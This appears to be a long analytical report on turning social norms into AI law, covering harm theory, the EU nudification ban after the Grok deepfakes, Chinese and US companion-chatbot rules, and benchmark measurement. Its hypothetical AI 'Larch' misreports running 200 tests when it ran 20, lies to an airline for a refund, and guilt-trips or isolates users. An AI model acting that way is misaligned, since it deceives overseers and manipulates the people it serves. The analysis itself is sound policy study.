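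Devlin's argument applies better to honesty than to the sexual conduct he had in mind. Bicchieri points out that markets and democracies depend on trust, and a model that routinely lied to millions of people might damage that trust. Hart could accept a law against such lying without accepting Devlin's general theory. But the case for the law would then be an argument about harm, based on evidence that the lies damage trust, and Mill could accept it too.

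### Wrongs without measurable injury

Suppose the student keeps the picture of his classmate on his own computer and she never finds out. She suffers no distress or illness and loses no friends. If he still wronged her, it is because he used her body as sexual material without her consent, which is a loss of dignity even if she doesn't know about it.

Cohen offers a way to count such cases as harms. He argues that harm is the event of wrongfully setting back someone's interests, not the condition the victim is left in. If a visitor enters your home and gives a speech you don't want, he sets back your interest in controlling what happens there, even if he damages nothing. The victim doesn't have to feel anything either. In another of Cohen's examples, a man secretly prevents a colleague from getting a raise the colleague didn't expect, which leaves the colleague worse off but causes no pain.

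This account fits AI images well, though Cohen doesn't apply it to them. The classmate has an interest in deciding who may see or depict her sexually, and the student sets back that interest when he makes the picture. The account doesn't require a law against every small intrusion, because Cohen thinks harm is necessary but not sufficient to justify interference. He wouldn't want the police to act against the man making the speech, for example.

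It is hard to decide which setbacks are wrongful. A cartoonist who draws a senator as a pig also depicts someone without consent, but few people would call that a harm the law should prevent. If we explain this by saying that satire of politicians is acceptable and sexual pictures of classmates are not, we rely on the same norms that the definition of harm was supposed to help us judge. Cohen accepts that the boundary is indeterminate, and would start from clear cases and reason by analogy to the disputed ones, much as courts do. That method can settle the classmate's case, but it helps less with a mildly suggestive picture of a celebrity.

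### Breaches as signs of danger

The law also has reason to act when a broken norm shows that an AI system's reports can't be trusted, even if nobody is harmed. Suppose Larch's developer asks it to test a piece of software, and Larch reports that it ran 200 tests when it ran only 20. The software works, so nobody loses anything. But the developer has learned that it can't rely on Larch's reports, including reports about faults that could injure someone. California's SB 53 reflects similar reasoning, since it requires developers to report certain deceptions even when they injure nobody.

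Two of Mill's examples support this kind of rule. He thought ordinary drunkenness was no business of the law, but he would have let it penalise a man for getting drunk if he had a previous conviction for violence while drunk. That man's drinking suggests a risk of further violence. Mill also discussed poisons, which have both innocent and criminal uses. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale but would have let the law require sellers to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. That record would make a later crime easier to trace without preventing honest purchases.

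These examples support duties to keep records, report and investigate, but they don't justify treating the lie about the tests as if it had already hurt somebody. Mill warned that governments can abuse preventive powers more easily than powers to punish, because almost any freedom could make some crime easier. How well a small lie predicts a dangerous one may also differ between models, so regulators would need evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere before restricting its use.

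### A rude answer, a sexual image and a lie

A user shows Larch a poem, and it replies that a bored child could have written it. Mill would leave this to the user's own judgement, and the user's hurt feelings don't count as harm in Feinberg's sense. The offence principle doesn't apply either, since the user can close the program and many people would find the remark funny. Even Devlin would struggle to show that rudeness about a poem threatens society. The answer would be different if Larch kept humiliating a suicidal teenager, because that could cause psychological harm and Mill excluded children from his principle.

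The sexual image of the classmate divides the theories more sharply. If the student shares it, he damages her reputation and takes unfair advantage of her, so Mill and Feinberg would probably both let the law intervene. If he keeps it secret, Mill's requirement of definite damage is hard to meet unless there is a real risk of a leak. The offence principle does not clearly support intervention, because nobody else sees the picture. People might be disgusted to learn that such pictures exist, but Feinberg warns against this argument in a passage on MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone who wants to punish unseen, harmless acts because their mere description offends people may really be relying on legal moralism, the view that the law may punish immorality as such.

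The argument from consent covers the secret picture without relying on anyone's disgust. On this view, a sexual image of an adult who agreed to it wrongs nobody, but Devlin's reasoning could support banning it if enough people thought it immoral. A law meant to prevent injury to reputation may ban only sharing an image, while one meant to protect consent can also ban making it. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from December 2026.

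Larch's lie to the airline is easier to classify, because it costs the airline money. Mill and Feinberg would both treat that as a harm, though a single refund hardly justifies a law about frontier models. It is harder to say who committed the wrong. According to Feinberg, bad luck can set back a person's interests, but only human beings, alone or in organisations, can "invade" them, either deliberately or through negligence. The user didn't ask for the lie, and Larch isn't human. On this account, a court would have to find that the user or the developer was at least negligent, for example because the developer knew that Larch often lied to get refunds and sold it anyway.

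The norm of honesty also has exceptions. If Larch negotiates the price of a used car, many buyers and sellers would accept a bluff about how much its user is willing to pay, but fewer would accept a false claim that another buyer has made an offer. A law against all deception by AI agents would forbid both, along with a harmless lie to keep a birthday party secret. The argument from warning signs is also weak here unless Larch deceives its own user or developer, because bluffing in a negotiation is little evidence that it would hide a fault.

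### Whose norms, and who decides?

The most familiar objection to norm-based laws is that norms differ. Mill observed that hardly any two countries or periods have drawn the same line between what people may and may not do, yet each regards its own rules as obvious. This is a practical problem for a model with users in a hundred countries. Millière replies that developers don't need to find the best possible set of values and can instead use a few broad norms that most people already accept, such as honesty and the avoidance of harm. Those norms work for the classmate's picture, but people who agree that honesty matters still disagree about bluffing over a car.

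A related fear is that majorities will turn their tastes into law. Mill asked whether a mostly Muslim country could justly ban pork for everyone because most of its citizens sincerely found eating it revolting. He thought not, because what a person eats is that person's own concern. Feinberg's requirement that nearly everyone find the conduct offensive is meant to protect minorities, but one of his examples shows how it can fail. He considered a Times Square billboard promoting gay sex a clear case for prohibition, yet some of the offense he expected may have come from prejudice rather than from the billboard's explicitness. Requiring an identifiable victim who did not consent is a better safeguard. A classmate pictured without her consent can object to the image, while a stranger who dislikes gay couples has no comparable complaint about a picture of two men who agreed to it.

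Norms also make poor legal rules because people seldom write them down. Bicchieri contrasts them with legal rules, which state who must follow them, when they apply and what the penalty is. A developer told only to respect "community values" would not know what to change in its model. Legislators can reduce this problem by using the norm as the reason for a law and naming specific conduct in the text, such as making a sexual image of a real person without their consent. Like other specific rules, a list of named conduct would need regular updating.

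Free speech is another objection, since most of what a chatbot produces is words and pictures. Feinberg describes the American Civil Liberties Union's 1963 position that the government should not suppress obscene material without evidence of a clear and present danger of serious harm. The organisation argued that censors make mistakes and that fear of censorship discourages unusual work that may be valuable. But American law has long restricted some speech that injures people, including fraud and defamation. A law against faked sexual images of real people could rest on the same ground if it left room for satire and news reporting, but a law against rude chatbots could not.

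### Community standards in court

American courts have more than fifty years of experience with a rule that depends openly on social norms. Marvin Miller had posted unsolicited brochures for sexual books, and one reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened it with his mother. California convicted him of distributing obscene material. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court used his appeal to set a new test for obscenity, which the constitutional right to free speech does not protect. Material is obscene only if it meets all three parts of the test:

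- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex.
- The work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The test answers several objections to norm-based laws. Publishers can read the statute to see which sexual conduct it covers, and works of serious value are protected even when a local majority dislikes them. The Court also accepted that norms vary, and allowed the jury to use California's standards instead of national ones. It reasoned that people in Maine did not have to accept whatever people in Las Vegas tolerated. Four of the nine justices dissented, and one of them, William O. Douglas, objected that the new test still gave people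 no fair warning of what was criminal.

Two Supreme Court decisions limited how far local norms could determine whether a work was obscene. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Court unanimously overturned a cinema manager's conviction for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream film with an Oscar-nominated performance. It held that juries did not have unlimited discretion to decide what was patently offensive. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), it held that juries should judge whether a work has serious value by what a reasonable person would find, not by community standards.

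The internet made it harder to decide which community's standards apply. Congress used community standards in a 1998 law to protect children from sexual material online, and opponents argued that a website visible everywhere would have to meet the standards of the strictest town in the country. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), the Supreme Court held that this problem alone did not make the law unconstitutional, but the justices disagreed about whether the standard should be local or national. Other courts later blocked the law for different reasons. A frontier model's developer would face the same difficulty under a community-standards rule. The developer could vary the model's answers by location, but it would have to learn each place's norms, and users can disguise where they are.

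The *Miller* obscenity test is a poor model for laws on faked sexual images because it depends on community standards, not on whether the person pictured consented. A faked nude of a classmate might be too mild to count as obscene even though she never agreed to it, while an explicit film of two willing adults might be obscene even though neither has any complaint. A rule based on consent would cover the faked nude but not the film, and a developer would not need to know how strict the user's community was.

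## How have governments turned social norms into rules for AI?

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, a rule that would cover the classmate's picture. China and several American states have chosen other norms and written them into rules differently. China requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", while California and Washington regulate how companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, treat their users.

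### The Grok images

The EU's ban came when it did because of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Grok gained picture-editing functions in late December 2025 (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture under her post, where her followers could see it. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, was the subject of one fake bikini picture (UA.News, *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*). Users also made sexualised images of children (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

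Outside researchers could only estimate how many such images Grok made. Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026), in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, give a rate of about 6,700 an hour in early January. That figure comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who reviewed 24 hours of posts by Grok's account on X, and it includes suggestive images as well as nudes. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined about 20,000 images from the week after Christmas and found people in minimal clothing in roughly half of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, an average of more than 11,000 an hour, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

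An 11-day average so far above Oh's count suggests that the researchers defined "sexualised" differently or covered different parts of Grok's output. They agree that Grok made thousands of these images an hour. None of the counts can show how many of the people pictured had consented, because a bikini picture looks the same with or without consent.

X at first blamed its users for their prompts, as AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes. Later in January it announced limits on the tool, but in June Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to Soares (2026) in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

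### Blocks in Asia, inquiries in Europe

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did so within a week. None needed a law on AI. Indonesia relied on a 2020 regulation that forbids online services from carrying or facilitating prohibited content, and Malaysia's regulator had already warned X about the country's ban on obscene and grossly offensive material online. All three restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. Governments can act within days under laws this broad, but, like the *Miller* test, these laws do not depend on consent.

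European regulators opened inquiries instead. The Record reported that in January the European Commission announced a formal investigation of X and Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Ireland's data protection authority began its own inquiry in February under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Seck and Maier point out that the DSA can address these images only when somebody shares them on a platform. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the DSA at the end of 2025, but for other breaches, including X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that on the day the nudification ban began, the Commission announced new requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta but no decision on X.

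Britain had a similar gap. Sharing an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent was already a crime, but the tools for making one were still legal to use in November 2025, according to the charity Internet Matters. The government brought an offence of creating such images into force in February 2026. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026, and the privacy regulator opened another in February. Ofcom said in February that its case could take months. It also said it could not investigate the making of images in the separate Grok app because of how the act treats chatbots. The act's drafters had been thinking of people posting things for others to see.

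### Whom the EU's ban covers

On 20 January, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act could include a ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*). Parliament and the member states' governments backed the idea in March. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the Omnibus that also postponed the high-risk rules, added the ban to Article 5, the act's list of prohibited practices. The ban has no compute threshold, so it applies to a website run by two people as well as to a frontier model.

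A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of these cases:

- The system's purpose is to make sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material on the same terms, with narrow exceptions such as police investigations.

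Nudify apps, which are advertised as tools for undressing people in photographs, fall under the purpose test, while Larch would fall under the test for general systems. Larch's developer would have to show that it had taken adequate precautions if a plain request were enough to get a fake nude of a stranger, but would probably not be responsible if Larch produced one only after being retrained on pornography. Köver explains that a person who removes the safeguards from an open model, which anyone can download and change, becomes responsible for the altered version. She also reports that AlgorithmWatch warns against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others.

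The ban may not cover every user, although Heinz and Batista Cabanas write that it targets users too. The regulation prohibits using a system for the purpose of making such images, but Article 2(10) of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), frees people from the duties of users when they act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A man who sells fake nudes is clearly covered, but a student who makes one of his classmate at home could argue that he is not. Criminal law might still apply to the student, though an EU directive that takes effect in 2027 does not require countries to punish someone for making such an image unless he then makes it accessible to the public. If he keeps the picture secret, the outcome may depend on his own country's law.

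### Identifiable, intimate, consenting

Soares explains that a person is identifiable under the GDPR if a face, name, location, online identifier or other distinguishing feature reveals who they are. The image must be realistic but need not be accurate. A believable nude body with a classmate's face counts even if the body looks nothing like hers, and so does a believable scene in an absurd setting. Physically impossible bodies and cartoons, such as a drawing of a senator as a pig, do not count.

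The EU ban gives "intimate parts" a narrow meaning. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, list the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts. They expressly exclude realistic images of partly nude people when none of these parts shows and there is no sexually explicit activity. The ban followed the Grok scandal, but it would not cover many of the images that caused the outcry, because they showed women in bikinis. The picture of Ebba Busch, for example, would be covered only if the bikini was transparent or the pose sexually explicit. British law is broader and treats breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear as intimate. The EU's narrower list, however, makes an image easier to classify.

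Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, raised a related objection in Soares's article. Some Muslim women would experience an AI-generated picture of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation of privacy, but a European court would see an ordinary portrait. A ban based only on consent could cover that picture. The EU's ban also depends on a shared list of body parts, so the victim's own sense of what is intimate makes no difference.

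Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the making of that particular material. According to SMARTmania's *Přísný zákaz AI porna. Evropská unie tvrdě zaklekla na „svlékací aplikace* (2026), the Czech regulator stresses that a general agreement to the use of a photograph is not enough. A company whose product is meant for intimate images, such as an app for adult performers, needs a reliable way to collect the depicted person's consent and demonstrate it later. A checkbox saying "I have permission" is hardly reliable, since the user is the person most likely to lie.

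### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The recitals suggest safeguards at several stages. A developer can remove sexual material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and outputs, look for patterns of abuse and act on complaints, but it does not have to do all of these. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned images or make them sufficiently unlikely, including when users try foreseeable workarounds. A developer that learns of a new workaround must respond to it.

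This standard should stay useful longer than a fixed list of filters, because it becomes stricter as filters improve. But the regulation doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, so a company whose model produces one banned image in 100,000 attempts cannot tell from the text whether it complies. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of people, and that users can get around those blocks too. If even the leading companies' state-of-the-art filters let some banned images through, a regulator will have to decide how many are acceptable.

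The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may settle some of these questions, but companies have had to comply with the bans since 2 December without a final version. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The first day of the ban

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the start of the ban. Nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still reachable in the EU that day, according to an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator, as summarised by Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party. The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The researchers uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman who does not exist. No site refused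 it, eight began to undress her without asking for payment, and five delivered a nude for free. Nine of the ten mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a tick-box.

The test images did not break the ban because the woman in them was not a real person. Using an invented woman was probably the only ethical way to run the test, and the result is still strong evidence against the sites because they had no way of knowing she was invented.

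National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the act, alongside the EU's AI Office. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their authorities fifteen months after the deadline, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Even after being appointed, an authority may lack the legal power to act. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares in June that her office had the skills to enforce the act but could not legally do so until the national parliament passed a law. Individuals and organisations can also file complaints or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times.

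Critics say the ban still places too much of the burden on victims. Belén Luna Sanz, who campaigns for women's digital rights, thinks requiring victims to be identifiable significantly raises the threshold for protection. Semenzin wants whoever makes or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence while the image is already circulating. The final text partly does this by requiring companies that sell systems for intimate images to be able to demonstrate consent. But a victim whose image was made with a general chatbot has to find the image, work out which system made it and persuade an authority that the safeguards were inadequate.

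Regulators could also pressure the businesses that nudify sites depend on. According to Grüne, all ten sites use the internet company Cloudflare, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five take payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The Commission's first requests went to app stores, Google Search and Meta. Those companies can help, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that 52.4% of traffic to the ten largest sites came from people who went there directly, and 25% from search. If the sites were removed from search results, they would keep most of their regular customers. Cutting off payment would probably hurt the sites more, since they are businesses.

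The EU ban would be less effective against free software. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* describes a test by AI Forensics of popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Seven of the top nine undressed a woman in an image in response to a plain six-word request, and only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation. The ban can apply to whoever supplies such a tool, because the result is foreseeable and needs no technical modification. But it would be harder to enforce against an anonymous developer outside the EU, because regulators would have to find the developer and collect the fine.

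The case for banning nudification tools is that the alternatives come too late. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* (2026), a Romanian account of the Commission's statement, quotes Virkkunen as saying that removing content after the harm has occurred is far from enough. Under the ban on suppliers, a regulator can act against a system that lacks safeguards before anyone has used it on a real photograph, which makes this one of the few social-norm rules that can apply before harm occurs.

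### Core socialist values in China

China's rules cover far more content but define much less of it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require anyone who offers such a service to the Chinese public to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve words that the Communist Party promotes as national ideals, including harmony, patriotism, integrity and friendship. The measures also list content that systems must not generate, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information.

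Unlike some of these prohibitions, the one on "damage to the national image" would look unfamiliar in other countries. If a user in Shanghai asks Larch whether the one-child policy was a mistake, officials might disagree about whether a frank answer is history or a slur on the country. Larch's developer can't tell from the measures which view would prevail, so it has good reason to make Larch avoid the subject. China's regulators have reduced this uncertainty for developers by attaching numerical compliance tests to the values, though a pass mark still leaves "harmony" undefined.

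The measures are firmer about who is responsible. A company that provides a generative service is legally responsible as a producer of online content, so it could not answer a complaint by pointing to its users' prompts, as X did. When the company finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

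The regulators weakened their accuracy requirement before finalizing it. Their April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version requires effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. The EU later made a similar change for general image generators, replacing a ban on an output with a requirement to take steps to prevent it.

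China also addressed consent before the EU did. Its January 2023 rules on synthetic media require companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person being edited and obtain their separate consent. The company only has to remind the user, so the prompt is close to the tick-box that European critics complain about.

### China's rules for human-like chatbots

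Since July 2026 China has also regulated services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules in December 2025, though it could change the details before adoption. The draft forbade companies to design services to replace users' social contacts, control their minds or make them addicted. It also forbade emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions.

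The draft's other duties were much more exact. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to show a pop-up suggesting a break. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. The service could not imitate an elderly user's relatives, which would stop a company from selling an elderly widow daily calls from a copy of her son.

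The two-hour rule is easy to follow and check, but it is only loosely connected to harm, since two hours of practising English with a chatbot hurts nobody. The phrase "controlling their minds" describes the harm much better but gives engineers almost nothing to implement. The drafters seem to have accepted that they needed both kinds of rule. The draft also reduces privacy, because a company that must notice extreme emotion or dependence has to keep monitoring its users' feelings.

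### Companion chatbots in California and New York

American legislators began with narrower duties. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, such as by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes systems that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, and video game characters that can talk only about the game. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a general-purpose model such as Larch may be a companion chatbot even if its developer sells it as an office assistant.

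New York's law, which took effect two months earlier, instead defines the systems it covers by their design. It applies to those that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Larch's developer would have a better argument in New York than in California that the law doesn't cover Larch, particularly if Larch never asks users how they feel.

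SB 243 requires these things of a company that runs a companion chatbot:

- It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- It must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service, and must publish the details.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.

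From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The clearest social norm in SB 243 is that a chatbot should be honest about being a machine. The rest of the law mostly concerns safety and barely regulates how chatbots treat their users. It would do very little for a lonely man whose chatbot turned him against his family. He already knows that he is talking to an AI, the protections for minors don't cover him, and the suicide protocol doesn't apply if he never mentions suicide.

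### Washington's list of manipulative techniques

Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closer to addressing that man's problem. Like SB 243, it requires disclosure and a protocol for self-harm, which in this law includes eating disorders. Companies must remind users every three hours, or every hour for minors, that the chatbot is artificial. If a company knows that a user is a minor, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must also take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", meaning those that draw the child into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or prolong one.

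Under the act, for example, a chatbot may not prompt a child to come back for companionship, imitate a romantic partner, or use excessive praise to create attachment. It may not act lonely or hurt when the child wants to stop talking or delete the account. It may not encourage the child to withdraw from family and friends or to keep secrets from parents, and it may not present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

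Most people would recognise this list as a description of a bad friend. People already enforce these norms on each other through disapproval, and legislators described the conduct precisely enough for a tester to check for it. For example, a tester can write a thousand conversations in which a child says goodnight and count how often the chatbot replies sulkily. Other items need more judgement. An AI tutor should praise a child who has finally understood fractions, but the word "excessive" leaves its developer to decide how much praise is too much.

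But Washington's list protects only minors. The lonely man's chatbot isolated him from his family, which the list prohibits, but because he is an adult, the act protects him only through disclosure and the self-harm protocol.

### Four drafting techniques compared

These laws usually combine two or more of four techniques: banning a named output, requiring a safeguard, appealing to general values, and creating a duty towards a vulnerable group. Each technique applies differently when Larch, playing a boyfriend, tells a 15-year-old girl who wants to go to bed that it will be miserable without her.

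Rules that name a banned output give the most certainty. A developer can train a filter on the EU's list of body parts, and a court can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rule. But everything off the list is allowed, so the EU's nudification ban covers neither the girl's conversation nor the bikini pictures. Washington uses the same method for conduct in a conversation, and its list covers Larch's line about being miserable almost exactly. If Larch's developer replaced the sulking with a daily streak that the girl loses by logging off, a lawyer would have to argue that the streak belongs among the examples too.

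A required safeguard covers more, because a company must prepare for misuse of a product it built for something else, but the company is less certain how much preparation is enough. It also changes what counts as a violation. If Larch's filters are adequate but one image of the classmate gets through, the developer has still complied as long as it fixes the fault, even though the classmate has been wronged. California's suicide protocol has the same limit. It might lead Larch to give the girl a crisis number if she talked about hurting herself, but it does not stop Larch from making her feel guilty about going to sleep.

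A law based on general values covers nearly everything, including conduct that nobody had thought of when it was written. China's draft ban on emotional manipulation could apply to the girl, to the lonely man and to the lost streak. But such a broad ban lets officials decide afterwards what it meant, and cautious developers will block harmless conversations to stay safe. How serious these problems are depends on who interprets the law. An independent court that publishes its reasons can slowly make the meaning of "manipulation" predictable, as American courts did to some extent with obscenity. Officials who can suspend a service without much explanation have less reason to make the meaning predictable.

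The EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI techniques since February 2025, for users of any age, but only if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could help the man who stopped sleeping and lost his job, but probably not a girl who stayed up for an extra half hour.

A duty towards a vulnerable group lets legislators impose stricter rules without treating every adult as a child. This fits Mill's principle, which excludes children. The certainty of such a duty depends on knowing who belongs to the group. California's duties to minors apply when the company knows the user's age, so a company may prefer not to ask, and a minor who claims to be 19 loses the protection. Checking everyone's identity would close that gap, but adults would have to hand over documents to talk to a chatbot. Age is also an imperfect measure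 of vulnerability, since a grieving adult may be easier to manipulate than a cheerful teenager.

Washington's list would be a better starting point for a law protecting adults than a broad ban on manipulation, though not all of it should carry over. Some adults want a chatbot to play a romantic partner, and a law against that would override their choice for their own good. But a law could forbid chatbots from pretending to suffer when users of any age log off, or from turning them against their families. Very few adults want either, so the ban would take away almost nothing they value, and it would have applied to the lonely man's case.

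## Can breaches of social norms be measured?

If a law bans chatbots from pretending to suffer when users log off, a court can decide whether a chatbot broke it by reading one conversation. But if the law applies only to chatbots that do this often, or if a regulator wants to compare two companies' models, someone has to measure how frequently it happens.

### From a norm to a count

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often Larch makes its users feel guilty about leaving. After choosing that norm, it has to write a rule for labelling breaches. "I'll be miserable without you" clearly counts, but the regulator must also decide whether "Come back soon!" or a sad-face emoji does. Next it collects conversations. Real ones show what users experience, but reading them invades privacy, and many end without a goodbye. Testers can instead write conversations that all include a goodbye. People or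 another AI model then label each conversation, and the regulator checks the labels by having someone else label the same conversations.

Each of these choices can change the result. If the labelling rule counts "Come back soon!", Larch's rate might rise from 2% to 30% without any change in Larch. Readers therefore need to know the labelling rule to interpret a published rate.

People can agree closely about what the norms are. For *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024), raters read statements about a country's customs and marked each one correct, incorrect or unsure. Their agreement was 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They judged only whether a norm exists, which is easier than deciding whether a particular conversation breaks it.

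### Cultural Compass

Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, automated most of this process. They first separated norms for how people treat each other from norms for how an AI system treats its user. One norm in their data is that guests in Egypt leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation for the host's hospitality. A chatbot can break this norm only indirectly, such as by advising a visitor to finish everything. A Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited applies to both people and chatbots.

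The classification also records each norm's culture and situation, and whether it concerns behaviour, belief or language. It includes whether the norm is worded as a command or a description, and whether people follow it because of the law or informal pressure.

The norms came from NormAd, a dataset of customs sorted by country. For each norm, the researchers combined four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation, with five scenarios. They wrote each combination with and without the country's name, which made 40 prompts per norm. In some scenarios the user challenges the norm or tempts the chatbot to break it. In others the chatbot has to respect a norm that nobody has mentioned, and in a control scenario the norm is irrelevant.

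One AI judge then read the prompt and picked the relevant norms from the list, and a second read the chatbot's response and decided whether it violated any of them. For norms between people, a response counted as a violation only if it encouraged, validated or justified the user's breach, so a chatbot that corrected a rude user would pass. Any norm the first judge misses goes unchecked, so if it overlooks the Egyptian one, the second judge can't catch the bad advice.

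Cheng and colleagues tested three models in May and June 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The table shows how often each model violated a norm.

| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms between AI and user, country not named | Norms between AI and user, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
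| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

The gap between Gemini and Claude is large, but the smaller differences may be due to chance, because each model answered each prompt only once. Naming the country helped Gemini with norms between people and seems to have made Claude slightly worse. All three models violated norms less often for Western countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden than for China or South Korea.

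Cheng and colleagues report no comparison between the judges' labels and people's, and they call that validation an important step for future work. Without it, the difference between countries could arise because the chatbots are worse at following Korean manners than British ones, or because the judges are worse at assessing them. The percentages also come from prompts that the researchers designed to test norms, so they don't mean that Gemini offended 22% of its real users. A regulator could use the method to find weaknesses worth investigating, but would need human checks before fining anyone over a score.

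### Why raters disagree about offence

Human checks bring their own problem. Suppose a user complains about his boss, and Larch replies with a joke about the boss's weight. Two raters label the reply offensive and a third doesn't. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which examines disagreements among AI models labelling the same material, distinguishes three causes that could apply here:

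- **Operational failure.** The rater made a mistake, for example by judging the user's complaint instead of Larch's reply.
- **Policy ambiguity.** The instructions didn't say whether "offensive" means offensive to the user, who laughed, or to the boss, who never saw the joke.
- **Value pluralism.** The rater understood the task and thinks jokes about weight are acceptable.

Each cause needs a different response. Better training reduces mistakes and a clearer rule removes ambiguity, but neither will make people with different values agree. Yet all three causes produce the same two-to-one vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, acknowledges that such a split could reflect a real difference in values or one rater misreading the post. If the difference is in values, taking the majority's label presents a value judgement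 as fact.

More raters make it easier to tell mistakes from real differences. In 2023 Aroyo and colleagues published DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety by many people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that DICES has 123 ratings per item and an agreement score of 0.24, compared with 0.44 for a dataset on politeness. One careless rater among 123 has little effect on the score, so such low agreement suggests that many raters applied different standards. The raters' demographic characteristics only weakly predicted their ratings.

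In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at who disagrees and about what by asking 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as one asking which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests, so people would probably agree more about ordinary ones.

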